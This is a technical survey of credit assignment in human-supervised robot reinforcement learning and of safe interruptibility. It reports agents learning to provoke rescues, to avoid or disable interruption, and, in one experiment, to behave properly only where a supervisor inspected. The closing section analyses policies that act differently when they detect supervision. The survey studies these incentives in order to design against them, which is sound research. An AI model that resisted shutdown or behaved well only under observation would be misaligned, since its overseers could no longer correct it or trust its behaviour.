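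Luo, Xu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train robots on twelve tasks, including seating a memory card, assembling the panels of a shelf, and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower. Each policy succeeded in all 100 test attempts. Most took between one hour and two and a half hours to train, and fitting a timing belt took six. Policies trained by imitation had an average success rate of 49.7%, although for ten of the tasks they had the same number of practice attempts and a comparable amount of human correction. They were also slower, taking 9.6 seconds per task compared with 5.4 for the reinforcement-learned policies. The rate of human intervention during reinforcement learning fell to zero on the tasks whose training curves the researchers plot.

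Human correction was essential for some of these skills. In a comparison on three tasks, Luo, Xu and colleagues gave the learner 200 demonstrations, far more than usual, but no interventions. Its success rate was 48% on the memory card task and 0% on a task where two arms assemble a car dashboard. It still reached 100% at flipping an object in a pan, so not every task needs human intervention. With neither demonstrations nor interventions, it failed at all three.

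The robots could also recover by themselves. When a person forced the gripper open mid-task, the robot grasped the object again. If it had a poor grip on a USB connector, it let go and picked it up again. A sloppy grasp deserves its high value when the robot goes on to correct it by grasping again itself. Luo, Xu and colleagues attribute these recoveries to the robot's own exploration during training. They show them as examples and give no success rates.

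Rescue credit therefore need not make the robot permanently dependent on the supervisor. As the supervisor steps in less often, the record includes more of the robot's own attempts at recovery, and any inflated values fall. In the plug example, p drops below 0.74 and the careful grasp regains its lead, unless the robot has learned to straighten the plug. But this correction depends on the supervisor holding back, and a cautious supervisor has good reason to continue stepping in if the robot keeps making the same mistake.

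### A car that steered for the edge of the road

The clearest example of a policy that sought out rescues comes from simulated driving. Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, trained a car to reach a destination past traffic, cones and warning triangles. A person with a steering wheel and pedals took over when they saw danger coming. The method, HACO, gives the car no reward for arriving, and all its information about good driving comes from the takeovers.

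Whenever the person replaces the car's action a_n with their own action a_h, training lowers Q(s, a_n) and raises Q(s, a_h). A Bellman update without a reward term then moves the value of each executed action towards

γQ(s′, a′)

plus a bonus for varied behaviour. This spreads the values back to earlier steps. Human actions acquire high values, and so do the steps that lead to a takeover. Li and colleagues explain that Q describes the mixed behaviour of car and person, so a policy that simply maximises it will fail when it has to drive alone.

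HACO therefore charges the car a cost at the first step of each takeover:

C = 1 − cos θ

θ is the angle between the car's action and the person's, where each action is a vector of steering and acceleration. The cost is 0 if the two point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. A separate critic, Q_int, estimates the total future cost, and the policy maximises Q − Q_int plus the bonus for variety.

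The full method worked well. Training took about 50 minutes and 30,000 steps, with the person in control for an average of 8,316 of them. Li and colleagues then tested the car without a guardian in 50 driving scenes not used in training. It reached the destination at a rate of 0.83, averaged over three runs, compared with 0.98 for the human expert. The best of the ordinary reinforcement learning methods reached 0.82, but it needed a million steps and had about 2,770 safety violations during training, compared with 30 for HACO. In a second simulator, CARLA, HACO reached only 0.35 in an unfamiliar town, matching a standard method trained for over 60 times as long.

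When Li and colleagues removed the penalty for takeovers, the car drove straight towards the edge of the road. During training this made the person take over repeatedly, which raised the car's estimated values. In the test nobody took over, and the car's success rate was 0.00. The policy favoured actions with high values, and steps that led to a takeover had high values, so the result requires no intention to exploit anyone, although Li and colleagues describe the car as learning to abuse the human expert.

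This experiment differs from the five-premise argument in one respect. HACO's high values came from the takeovers themselves, and it had no reward for success that could be credited to a mistake. The experiment shows that a policy can learn to depend on rescues when its values describe mixed behaviour, but not that a reward for finishing the task would have the same effect.

In another version, every takeover carried a fixed penalty of 1, whatever the two actions were. This car stayed parked at its starting point and also scored 0.00. People react with a delay, so the car may already be steering out of trouble by the time the person grabs the wheel. A fixed penalty then counts as heavily against a correct action as a wrong one, and the car fails to learn how to drive. The cosine penalty is small if the car is already doing what the person does.

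Li and colleagues also had the person intervene less often and keep control for longer each time, and the success rate fell to 0.397. This agrees with HIL-SERL's advice against long interventions, but a simpler explanation is that HACO penalizes the car only when a takeover begins, so fewer takeovers give it fewer penalties to learn from.

Each of these experiments had one human subject, and some ran only once because human time was scarce. The two scores of 0.00 are still fairly convincing, since each came with distinctive behaviour that the method's design can explain. The score of 0.397 is weaker evidence, because a different person or a second run could have changed it considerably.

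The paper also contains a safety guarantee that illustrates how little mixed behaviour can tell us about the policy. Li and colleagues prove an upper limit on the expected danger during training, which is

(1 / (1 − γ)) × (ε + κ + γε²K / (1 − γ))

In this formula, ε limits how often the person's own actions are unsafe, κ limits how often they fail to stop an unsafe action by the car, and K measures the range of actions they tolerate. The formula has no term for the car's driving skill, so a car that repeatedly headed for the edge would satisfy the guarantee as long as the person kept stopping it.

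### Taking the credit back

HACO penalizes takeovers themselves. Several later methods instead change what the robot learns from the steps leading up to a takeover.

*Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) does this without a learned value function. Its system, Sirius, keeps learning while the robot does its job. A person watches to make sure every task gets done, so all the recorded attempts end in success. Standard methods for learning values from stored data struggled with these records, which makes sense, because learning to distinguish bad actions from good ones requires some failures.

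Sirius uses the timing of the takeovers instead. It sorts the recorded steps into demonstrations, the robot's ordinary steps, human interventions, and the robot's steps just before an intervention. The policy then learns by weighted imitation, which maximises the average of

w(s, a) log π(a | s)

where w is the weight of the step. Interventions get a high weight, because they show what to do in situations that the robot can't handle. The steps just before an intervention get a low weight, because the person evidently thought that the robot was about to fail. This weakens the pull to copy the mistake, though it doesn't push the policy away from it. The complete system improved success rates by 8% in simulation and 27% on real robots over the best earlier methods, on two tasks each.

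PACT, the method of Liu, Liu and colleagues, keeps HIL-SERL's critic but lowers its targets for the steps that seem to have caused the trouble:

1. Before practice begins, a small network learns from 20 demonstrations to estimate how far a task has progressed. For step t of a demonstration with T steps, the correct answer is taken to be t/T.
2. After an attempt that succeeded with human help, the network estimates the progress at every step. If the estimate drops by more than 0.045 within four steps, the computer marks the start of a suspect stretch. The stretch ends when progress starts to rise steadily again or, failing that, just before the takeover.
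3. At the takeover, the computer compares the critic's value for the robot's action, a_r, with its value for the supervisor's action, a_h. The correction is A = max(Q(s, a_r) − Q(s, a_h), 0).
4. The computer subtracts a share of A from the Bellman target of each step in the suspect stretch. It subtracts the full amount at the end and only about 5% at the start, because early steps are less clearly to blame.

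Suppose the critic scores the robot's action at 0.6 and the supervisor's at 0.5. The person's decision to take over implies that this ranking is wrong, so A is 0.1. The target for the last suspect step falls by 0.1, and the target for the first falls by 0.005. PACT also trains the policy directly to move towards the supervisor's action and away from the one the supervisor rejected.

The rule for A can miss an overestimate. If the critic values the supervisor's action at 0.8 and the robot's at 0.7, the order is right, so A is zero. But if the robot would actually fail from there, 0.7 is far too high, and the mistake keeps its undeserved credit. Liu, Liu and colleagues describe the correction as a push in the right direction rather than a precise value for each step, and they warn that the progress estimates may go wrong in tasks with repetitive movements or temporary setbacks.

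Across the five tasks, PACT's average success rate was 82.5%, compared with 58.0% for HIL-SERL. The average intervention rate fell from 47.1% to 32.3%, and training time fell from 81 minutes to 63. The biggest gain was in the hardest task, moving a part from one peg to another, where success rose from 10.0% to 62.5%. The paper doesn't specify whether a person could intervene during the attempts used to measure success, so the robot may not have achieved these rates on its own.

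In *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs*, Fang, Huang and colleagues (2026) assign credit more strictly with HABC, a method that divides each attempt according to who was in control. The final result applies to the whole attempt if nobody intervened, and otherwise only to what the policy did after the last intervention. For example, if the robot crumples a paper bag, a person straightens it, and the robot then puts a bottle inside, the robot gets credit for inserting the bottle but not for crumpling the bag. The person's straightening serves as an example to imitate.

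Under this rule, a later failure also doesn't count against the supervisor's actions. But the robot's steps before the takeover get no label, so they don't count as failures either. HABC needs failures from elsewhere, and Fang and colleagues' data collection provides them. When the robot was failing, an operator took over and finished the task in about half of the cases, and the rest were recorded as unassisted failures. In the plug example, rescuing only half of the sloppy grasps would give them a success rate of 0.475 in the data, well below the careful grasp's 0.70. Collecting data this way would therefore have been enough to prevent the wrong choice.

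HABC trains two estimates from the labelled data. One is v, the chance that the current policy will succeed from a given situation, and the other is the number of steps still needed. Let A_v be the improvement in the chance of success that follows an action (measured on a logarithmic scale of odds), and A_e the number of steps that the action saved compared with what the critic expected. Successful robot actions then enter the imitation training with weight

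g = 1 + tanh((1 − v)A_v + vA_e)

which lies between 0 and 2. When success is doubtful, g depends mostly on whether the action improved the odds. When success is likely, it depends mostly on whether the action saved time.

Fang and colleagues tested HABC on three tasks that used two arms to handle soft objects, running 50 trials for each policy. Policies trained only on demonstrations succeeded in 36% of attempts at filling and zipping a pencil pouch, 44% at putting a bottle into a paper bag, and 12% at packing a snack bag. The first period of practice with HABC raised these rates to 60%, 78% and 22%. After further rounds, in which the weight g also applied to the interventions, the rates reached 92%, 88% and 38%.

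Recap handles sparse outcomes by computing how much better or worse an action was than expected and adding the result to the policy's input as a short piece of text. Users can then ask the policy for good actions. Fang and colleagues object that Recap allows for some practice data being less reliable than others but doesn't explicitly handle the boundary between robot and human control within an attempt. If a rescue makes the robot's earlier mistake look better than expected, that mistake may enter training as an example of a good action.

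In ReF-HIL, Luo, Wang and colleagues compare the robot's actions with a fixed point of reference. A separate learner uses successful human experience to produce a reference action a_ref for each situation and an estimate of its value. The main critic then splits every value into two parts:

Q(s, a) = B(s) + D(s, a)

B(s) is the value of the reference action in situation s, and D(s, a) is how much better or worse action a is. When a person takes over, the computer lowers D for up to ten of the robot's preceding actions, which cover about one second. It lowers D until, on average, these actions are worth less than the reference action by at least the penalty for one time step. B does not change, so the correction reduces the value of the mistake without reducing the value of a good action in the same situation.

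This corrects only the comparison between actions, so B may still be too high in a situation that nobody could rescue. The supervisor can therefore mark a situation as unrecoverable, and both critics then learn a value that assumes no later success. Proxy value propagation, a 2023 method that Li, Peng and Zhou helped develop, also ranks human actions above the robot actions they replace. ReF-HIL applies its ranking to the moments before the takeover too, when the mistake is more likely to have happened.

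A one-second window is simple, but it can include actions that were not mistakes. If the robot made its mistake two seconds before the takeover and was already recovering, the correction is applied to the recovery. PACT's progress estimates may locate the mistake more accurately, though they require another network that can be wrong. HABC avoids blaming good actions by leaving everything before the takeover unlabeled, but it also learns less from each intervention.

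In tests without human intervention, ReF-HIL succeeded in 91.7% to 100% of attempts on five real tasks, including unscrewing a bottle cap and routing two cable branches. Each figure comes from three batches of 20 attempts. The robot first reached 90% success after 18 to 63 minutes of active training. Besides the new values, the method includes a "fence" that keeps the policy close to the range of actions people took.

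### How much the credit rule contributes

All these methods do more than change who gets credit for a rescue. The closest comparison that each offers for its credit rule is as follows:

| Method | Comparison | What changes besides the credit rule |
|---|---|---|
| PACT | Inserting a block, with and without the lowered targets: 90% against 60% after 30 minutes | Nothing else |
| ReF-HIL | Routing cables, with and without the new values: 95.0% against 46.7% | The reference values learned from human successes |
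| HABC | The method with its success estimate alone, against a filter adapted from Recap | The kind of critic, and graded weights in place of a cut-off |
| Sirius | The complete system against earlier methods | The extra weight on interventions, among other things |

Only PACT's comparison isolates the credit rule. When Liu, Liu and colleagues kept the lowered targets but removed the direct training on the supervisor's actions, success was 80%, so the credit rule seems to have mattered more than the direct training. But they made this comparison on a single task and don't report how many attempts the percentages represent. The average gain over all five tasks comes from both components together.

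Much of the benefit of ReF-HIL's new values may have come from giving useful early steps more credit, rather than from giving mistakes less. Luo, Wang and colleagues examined the critic on one successful cable-routing attempt. After about five minutes of training, the version without the new values was off by an average of 0.648, mostly because it underrated steps far from the end of the task. The full version was off by 0.136.

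Fang and colleagues' comparison is also weak evidence about Recap itself, because their filter borrows Recap's idea of selecting actions with a threshold but leaves out the text input that Recap gives the policy. Their other main comparison, with and without the estimate of remaining steps, uses the same credit rule in both conditions.

The baseline's results also vary widely between laboratories. HIL-SERL succeeded in every test attempt for its own developers, averaged 58.0% in Liu, Liu and colleagues' experiments, and scored between 0% and 16.7% in those of Luo, Wang and colleagues. The robots, tasks and training times differed, and a method's developers usually know best how to run it. These differences make it hard to tell whether a better credit rule raises the success rate a robot can eventually reach or mainly gets it there sooner. To find out, a team could train two policies with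 the same supervisor and the same schedule of help, changing only the credit for the steps before each takeover, until both stop improving. Testing both policies without the supervisor would then show whether the undeserved credit had done lasting harm.

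## When the robot learns to avoid being corrected

A supervisor sometimes stops a robot that was about to earn a reward. If this keeps happening in the same place, the robot may learn to avoid that place, even if the supervisor had no complaint about its work.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that can either sort boxes indoors or go outside to fetch more. Fetching earns a larger reward because it matters more to the owner. But it rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to switch the robot off and carry it inside.

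Suppose a completed trip is worth 1.0, an interrupted trip is worth nothing, and the same time spent sorting is worth 0.6. The robot cannot see the weather from indoors. Going out then earns an average of

0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

so a robot that learns from its average results will stay inside. If the owner later fits a waterproof cover, nobody needs to interrupt the robot any more, but the finished policy still sorts boxes for 0.6 when it could earn 1.0. The policy depends on the supervisor even though nobody ever rescued it from a mistake.

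The outcome depends on how much reward an interrupted trip earns. If the robot could start sorting as soon as it was back inside, so that an interrupted trip earned 0.3, going out would earn 0.65 on average and the robot would keep doing it. If interruptions earned more reward than the robot's own work, as they did for the sloppy grasp of the plug, the robot would have a reason to cause them. Orseau and Armstrong want a robot to learn neither to prevent interruptions nor to seek them.

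### Safe interruptibility

*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) argues that a kill switch is easy to install, but that it is hard to train a system so that it does not learn to avoid being switched off. The paper therefore considers it misleading that newspapers described this work as a "big red button" for dangerous AI.

Orseau and Armstrong call a learning system *safely interruptible* if, despite repeated interruptions, it learns to act as well as it could if nobody ever interrupted it again. In symbols, as training time t grows,

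V*(s_t) − V^π(s_t) → 0

Here V*(s_t) is the most future reward any policy could earn from the current situation, and V^π(s_t) is what the robot's own policy would earn. Both assume no further interruptions. The warehouse robot that stays indoors fails this test, because its policy earns 0.6 where 1.0 is possible.

The guarantee holds only if an interruption temporarily replaces the robot's actions, as if the robot had switched to another policy, and leaves the rewards for the robot's own actions unchanged. The robot must also keep trying every action in every situation. Interruptions may become more likely over time, but the robot must still sometimes complete a trip without one. If it rained on every trip, the robot would have no record that a completed trip is worth 1.0.

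Whether a robot meets the definition depends on one term in its learning rule. We can treat "switched off and carried in" as one of two actions that can happen outdoors, with a value of 0. The other action, fetching boxes, has a value of 1.0. The robot then has to calculate the value of the earlier step, going through the door.

*Q-learning*, a classic off-policy algorithm, uses the target

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

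where the maximum runs over all the actions a′ available in the next situation. The best action outdoors is fetching, so going out is worth 1.0 (ignoring the discount for one step), and the robot goes out. The rainy trips lower only the value of being carried in, and the maximum passes over that action.

*Sarsa*, which takes its name from the sequence state, action, reward, state, action, uses the target

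r + γQ(s′, a′)

where a′ is the action that actually came next. On half of the trips a′ is fetching and on the other half it is being carried in, so going out is worth 0.5 and the robot stays inside. Orseau and Armstrong show that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. The update takes a′ from the robot's own policy, whatever happened in the rain.

### What different algorithms learn

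Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended this analysis to anything that changes a robot's actions on their way from the policy to the motors. They start from the *Markov decision process*, the standard model in reinforcement learning. It consists of the possible situations S and actions A, the probability P_S(s′ | s, a) of each next situation, the reward R(s, a) and the discount factor γ. To this they add P_A(a | π, s), the probability that the robot carries out action a in situation s when its policy is π. The result is a *Modified-Action Markov Decision Process*:

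(S, A, P_S, P_A, R, γ)

If nobody interferes, P_A(a | π, s) is π(a | s). With a human supervisor who takes over at times, P_A is the mixed behaviour π_mix. Because P_A may depend on the whole policy, the model also covers supervisors who examine what the policy would do in other states, or inspect the network itself, before letting the robot move. P_A can also represent the effects of worn motors and software speed limits.

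Training can favour two ways of escaping such modifications. A robot may steer towards situations where the supervisor interferes less, for example by moving out of sight or disabling its off switch. Langlois and Everitt call this an *adversarial state incentive*. It may also choose its behaviour so as not to trigger interference in the first place, for example by looking harmless under inspection, which they call an *adversarial policy incentive*. They worked out which incentives arise under four kinds of learning:

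| Algorithm | What stands for the future in each update | What it learns, if it converges | Incentives to escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best action in the next situation | The best policy for a world without modifications | None |
| Virtual Sarsa | An action drawn from the robot's own policy | The same | None |
| Empirical Sarsa | The action actually carried out | A policy that allows for later modifications but not for one at the current step | State only |
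| Evolution strategies | Nothing: they vary the whole policy and keep what earns most | The policy with the highest reward while the modifications are in force | State and policy |

Earlier experiments by Leike and colleagues had suggested that the outcome depended on whether a method was off-policy or on-policy. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample. Langlois and Everitt class it as on-policy because it learns about the robot's current policy, yet it reaches the same result as Q-learning. The result depends instead on whether the next action in the update comes from the policy or from the mixed behaviour.

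HIL-SERL takes its next action from the current policy, so it resembles Virtual Sarsa and should be fairly safe from the warehouse problem. But the proofs assume a table with a separate entry for every situation and action, and training that visits every entry repeatedly. Robots that learn from camera images have no such table. Langlois and Everitt add that random exploration may not be enough to fill one, since the supervisor can block the actions the robot tries. A supervisor who takes over every time the plug is crooked blocks the robot's actions in this way.

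To compare the algorithms, Langlois and Everitt built a small task with a flaw in its reward. The program chooses whether to work in a simulation or in reality, and in either one it can complete the task or exploit the flaw. Completing the task gives a reward of 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw gives 1 in the simulation and 3 in reality. One time in ten, the program lands in the place it did not choose. Whenever it enters reality, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the attempt, with a penalty of 3.

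Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa chose reality and exploited the flaw in both places, so the supervisor kept aborting their attempts. The task's rewards imply that they averaged −2.6 per attempt. Empirical Sarsa also exploited the flaw in both places but chose the simulation, where nobody intervened, and averaged 0.6. The evolution strategy chose reality and exploited the flaw there, but behaved properly in the simulation. It averaged 2.7. A program that always completed the task in reality would have averaged 1.8.

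The most successful policy therefore behaved well only where the supervisor was looking. Langlois and Everitt compare this to a "treacherous turn", in which a system cooperates until it has the chance to do otherwise. The evolution strategy did not need to represent the supervisor to find this policy, because it only had to keep the variants that scored best. Langlois and Everitt argue that the low-scoring policies of Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa may be the most desirable of the four, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious.

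They also tried two grid games from Leike and colleagues. In one, a supervisor may freeze the player before it reaches the goal unless the player first disables an off switch. In the other, the player can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves become random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky, because they ignore changes to their actions whether those changes come from a supervisor or from damage they have done to themselves. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided the whisky but disabled the switch.

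### Which action to record

A designer can get the right behaviour in both games by choosing which action to store. At a modified step, the computer can store either the action the policy proposed or the one the robot carried out. The discussion so far assumes that it stores the one the robot carried out.

Suppose the warehouse computer stores "fetch boxes" for every trip, including those that ended with a person carrying the robot in. Fetching now has a recorded average of 0.5, and even Q-learning keeps the robot indoors. Only the label on the rainy trips has changed. The interruption is no longer recorded as a different action, so it looks like a result of fetching boxes.

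If a supervisor's interventions lead to reward, storing the action the robot proposed, rather than the one carried out, teaches the robot to rely on correction instead of avoiding it. The record then pairs the robot's bad command with a good result, as it does when a robot trains behind a safety filter.

For permanent modifications, though, the robot should store the action it proposed. A robot whose worn shoulder moves only half as far as commanded needs to learn what its commands achieve. Langlois and Everitt note that Q-learning would avoid the whisky if it learned from the moves the player chose before the whisky randomised them. The method works only if the modification depends on just the current situation and what the policy would do in it. It doesn't work for the supervisor who checks the policy in a simulation, because no single stored action captures what that supervisor reacts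 to.

### Penalising interventions

An algorithm that ignores interventions also discards the supervisor's knowledge. If a person stops the arm because the plug is scraping the circuit board, but the reward only measures whether the plug is in, the algorithm learns to scrape the board.

RLIF, which Luo, Dong and colleagues presented in 2024, goes to the other extreme and makes interventions the whole reward. As *MILE* describes it, the robot gets a negative reward where the supervisor intervenes and zero everywhere else. If the penalty is 1 and the takeovers that follow an action come k₁, k₂ and so on steps later, the action's value is the average of

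−(γ^k₁ + γ^k₂ + …)

With a discount factor of 0.99, an action that leads to a single takeover 20 steps later has a value of about −0.82. Nobody has to write a reward for the task. The supervisor's corrections don't have to be good either, because the robot learns from the takeover itself. Methods of this type can therefore produce a policy better than the human's own actions, as Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *GAINS*.

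However, RLIF makes a strong assumption about the supervisor. According to *Q-OIL*, it models a person who responds to the robot's current action and steps in when that action is clearly worse than what a reference policy would do. A policy that nobody interrupts is a good one if people behave this way, but the robot will learn to avoid rain if they also step in because of rain.

In the warehouse example, a penalty can remove the protection that Q-learning gives. Suppose the robot loses c on its last step before each interruption, which is the step through the door. Going out is then worth 1.0 − 0.5c, and the robot stays inside once c exceeds 0.8. If the reward comes only from interventions, the robot earns nothing for the boxes, and any penalty keeps it inside. Li and colleagues trained a simulated car that ended up this way, staying parked when every takeover carried a fixed penalty.

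RLIF has had mixed results in other groups' tests. In simulations with 15 training episodes, *MILE* found that RLIF did as well as the paper's own method at inserting a peg but was unreliable on other tasks. When four people supervised training on two simulated tasks for *Q-OIL*, neither RLIF nor HIL-SERL learned the tasks within 8,000 and 12,000 steps. But on a longer task in which an arm arranges boxes, Zhang and colleagues measured a success rate of about 50% for RLIF and 27% for HIL-SERL. Each of these groups was promoting its own method, and some of the training runs were short. The results suggest that RLIF needs a lot of data, but they don't show that its approach fails.

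A milder approach is to keep the task reward and add a small penalty. Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026), in *Res-HIL*, start with a policy trained by imitation, leave it unchanged, and train a second network to add corrections to its actions. Success earns 10 and failure costs 2. When a person intervenes, the robot's last three steps lose

0.05 × 0.6^i

where i is 0 for the step just before the takeover, 1 for the one before it and 2 for the one before that. The older steps lose less because they are less certain to have caused the trouble. One intervention costs 0.098 in total, and only the first two in each attempt count, so the penalties never add up to more than about 0.2. A robot that did nothing in order to avoid them would give up a reward of 10.

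Even this small penalty made a large difference. On an easy version of a peg-in-hole task, the full method reached 100% success in 8 minutes. Without the penalty, it reached 92% after 30 minutes, had not converged, and still needed frequent help. Iavorskaia and colleagues also train the correcting network to copy what the person did, and without this copying, success after 30 minutes was 20%. The penalty teaches the robot what to avoid but not what to do instead, which may be why it worked best alongside the copying. The comparison covers one easy task, so the effect may differ on harder ones.

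### When nobody intervenes

*MILE* is not alone in counting the absence of an intervention as approval. Expert Intervention Learning, by Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, places constraints on a learned cost function so that it takes account of the actions that the expert let pass. *MILE* goes further and models the decision itself. It assumes that people intervene with probability

Φ(Q(s, a_h) − Q̄_r − c)

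Q(s, a_h) is the value of the action the person would take, and Q̄_r is the average value of the actions they expect from the robot. The constant c is the effort of taking over, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. With a real robot, the person has to predict the action because they cannot see it before it happens.

Suppose the person's own action is worth 2.0 and c is 1. They take over with a probability of 69% if they expect the robot to choose an action worth 0.5, and 31% if they expect one worth 1.5. A step without an intervention is therefore about 2.2 times as likely when the robot is doing well, so it is evidence of approval. But if taking over is a nuisance and c is 3, the probabilities fall to 7% and 0.6%. The person then rarely steps in either way, so not intervening is almost no evidence of approval. A team that wants to learn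 from the absence of interventions should make the controls easy to grab.

*MILE* has no access to these values during training. It assumes that people choose better actions more often, so it can replace differences in value with differences in the log-probability of actions. It then trains two networks together, one for the policy and one for what the person expects of the robot. Half of the training objective is to predict when the person steps in, and half is to predict what they do.

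The simulated supervisors in its experiments decided when to step in by the same formula the method assumes, so the method had a correct model of them from the start. The trials with people are better evidence. In one, a single person supervised a real robot arm that had to drop an eight-sided block through a matching hole. The policy reached 80% success after four rounds of three attempts each, while the imitation methods it was compared with barely improved. In a study with ten participants, who controlled the robot about 30 to 40% of the time, the model predicted their interventions better than an ordinary neural network did.

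The model is based only on the current situation. As *MILE* acknowledges, people sometimes wait to see whether a failing robot recovers. During that wait, the model counts the lack of intervention as mild approval of the mistake.

### Do interventions mark the faulty action?

Much of this depends on the rarely tested assumption that the robot's action just before a takeover is worse than its other actions. *Q-OIL* studied eight supervisors and recorded about 200,000 steps. For each task, the researchers trained a strong reference policy and its value function, and used them to score every action by the robot and the supervisor.

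Relative to the best available action, the robot's actions were almost exactly as good when people stepped in as when they did not. The difference was in recent progress (the change in the reference value over the preceding steps), which had levelled off or fallen before takeovers. Penalising only the final step will therefore often punish an action that was no worse than usual, while the fault lies somewhere in the steps before it.

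A simple rule based on stalled progress predicted takeovers better than a rule based on bad actions. On data held back from the fitting, it caught 61% of the steps with takeovers, compared with 45% for the bad-action rule. But only 17.5% of the steps it flagged had takeovers, compared with 11% for the bad-action rule and 8% for random guesses. Stalled progress explains some of the timing of takeovers, but much of it remains unexplained.

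Their corrections were also mediocre. The person's action had a higher reference value than the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, so taking over brought no immediate improvement in roughly a third to a half of cases. The average human action during an intervention led to a path about three times as long as the best one, compared with about twice as long for actions in full demonstrations. The robot ended 30% of interventions further from the goal than it started.

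This weakens the case for methods that assume the human action is always better. PACT, for instance, lowers the value of the robot's earlier steps whenever its critic ranks the robot's action above the supervisor's, and on these figures the critic would often have been right. But the reference policy may also score human actions too harshly. It favours one way of doing the task, so a person who grasps an object from the other side gets a lower score even when the plan is sound. People also need a moment to adjust after taking over, so an intervention may start badly and still end well.

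Interventions in the study were useful as hints about where to explore, and *Q-OIL* uses them in this way. It gives every human-controlled step a bonus b, which would normally have the same effect as in Li and colleagues' car that steered for the edge of the road. With b at 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.99, an ordinary critic would pass on a bonus of about 0.45 to the action ten steps before the takeover. To prevent this, the method trains two critics with the targets

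task critic: r + γQ_task(s′, a′)

optimistic critic: r + b + γQ_task(s′, a′)

The optimistic critic guides the policy, but both critics use the task critic's estimate of future value, and the task critic never receives the bonus. The bonus therefore raises the value of the human's own steps but not of the steps that led to the takeover. In simulation, success stayed steady for values of b between 0.01 and 0.5, whereas with a single critic it fell as the bonus grew. Some of the bonus could still leak into the steps before a takeover, because neural networks tend to give similar situations similar values, and the moments just before and after a takeover look much alike.

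On a real two-armed robot, this method put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 50% of 30 attempts, while the best rival method never succeeded. Humans accounted for 18% of training steps, compared with 25% for the rival. In a second task, pouring coffee beans from a test tube, the method succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 30% for the rival, but over only ten attempts.

The timing of interventions is unreliable even when the same person judges the same event. Zhang and colleagues showed two operators 100 videos of a robot failing at various tasks. Each operator watched every video five times and marked when they would step in. More than half of the marks differed by over a third of a second, and for one operator 13% differed by over 3.3 seconds. The three steps that *Res-HIL* penalises cover less than half a second, so such a penalty can easily miss the mistake.

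Zhang and colleagues keep a penalty of 1 on the step before each takeover, against a reward of 10 for success, but their critic estimates the whole range of possible returns for an action instead of a single average. During practice, the robot compares several candidate actions and picks the one with the best average over the lower part of its range. Suppose one action always returns 6, and another returns 10 or 4 with equal chance. The second has a higher average, 7, but its worst 70% of outcomes average only 5.7, so the robot picks the first.

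With this method, the box-arranging arm succeeded in 94% of attempts without help. When the researchers removed the cautious choice of actions, success fell by 13.4% and the robot broke safety limits an average of 28 more times during training. In these simulations, a person decided when to intervene, but a trained program supplied the corrections. For the two tasks where the method had its clearest lead, including the boxes, the researchers had trained that program with the same method, which may have given the method an advantage. On two real tasks, where people made the corrections, the method passed 90% success within 35 to 60 minutes. Attempts with any intervention counted as failures, though the supervisor was still standing by.

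This method is designed to steer the robot away from likely interventions, so it has the warehouse problem too. A supervisor who steps in for reasons unrelated to the task will make the robot more cautious about the wrong things. Supervisors' habit of stepping in when progress stalls offers some protection, because they will also correct a robot that stands still to avoid correction.

### Ignoring, penalising or crediting

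A team that records an intervention has to decide how it should affect the value assigned to the robot's earlier actions. If training ignores the intervention, the supervisor's knowledge is lost. If training penalises it, the robot may learn to avoid being corrected, and if training credits the outcome to the robot, the robot may learn to rely on being rescued. The choice between these risks depends on why the supervisor stepped in and whether they will still do so after training.

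It is right to ignore an interruption when its cause is unrelated to the quality of the robot's work and will be absent once the robot is in use, such as rain before the waterproof cover arrives or a colleague who needs the table for ten minutes. The computer should then store the action that was carried out and take the next action in its update from the robot's policy. The supervisor should also let some attempts run to the end.

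A penalty makes sense when the supervisor can see harm that the reward leaves out, such as the scraped circuit board. It should be small compared with the reward for finishing the task and cover a long enough stretch to include the mistake. It works best if people step in for the same reasons, so a team should agree on those reasons beforehand. A supervisor who stops the robot for rain as well as for scraping could press a different button for each, and the computer could apply the penalty only to the scraping.

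Crediting the robot with the outcome is right when the help will still be available in use, as with a permanent safety filter or staff on call. The owner will then get the combined behaviour of robot and helper, and a robot that planned as if it were alone would be needlessly cautious. But the reward should include a penalty for needing help. In the plug example, the sloppy grasp succeeds 95% of the time with a person present and the careful grasp 70%, so the sloppy grasp is the better choice only if the penalty for each rescue is less than 0.25 of the reward for a success.

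## When the robot can perceive whether it is being supervised

A supervisor must be present to penalise or rescue the robot. If the robot can perceive whether a supervisor is present, it can learn to work differently in supervised and unsupervised attempts.

### When a presence cue changes the best policy

Suppose a supervisor is present in a share p of training attempts. Let J₁(π) be the average reward that policy π earns with the supervisor there, and J₀(π) the average without. Training then favours the policy with the highest

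pJ₁(π) + (1 − p)J₀(π)

If the observations contain a presence cue, the policy can choose its actions separately for each case and reach the maximum of both J₁ and J₀. Without a cue, a single way of behaving has to serve both cases, so the robot can only maximise the weighted average. It can never do better this way than with the cue:

p max J₁ + (1 − p) max J₀ ≥ max [pJ₁ + (1 − p)J₀]

If the same behaviour is best with and without the supervisor, the robot gains no training reward by acting differently when supervised. Otherwise, the policy with the highest training reward acts differently when the supervisor is there. A supervisor who adds the same bonus to every attempt changes the rewards but not which behaviour is best, so the robot has no reason to act differently.

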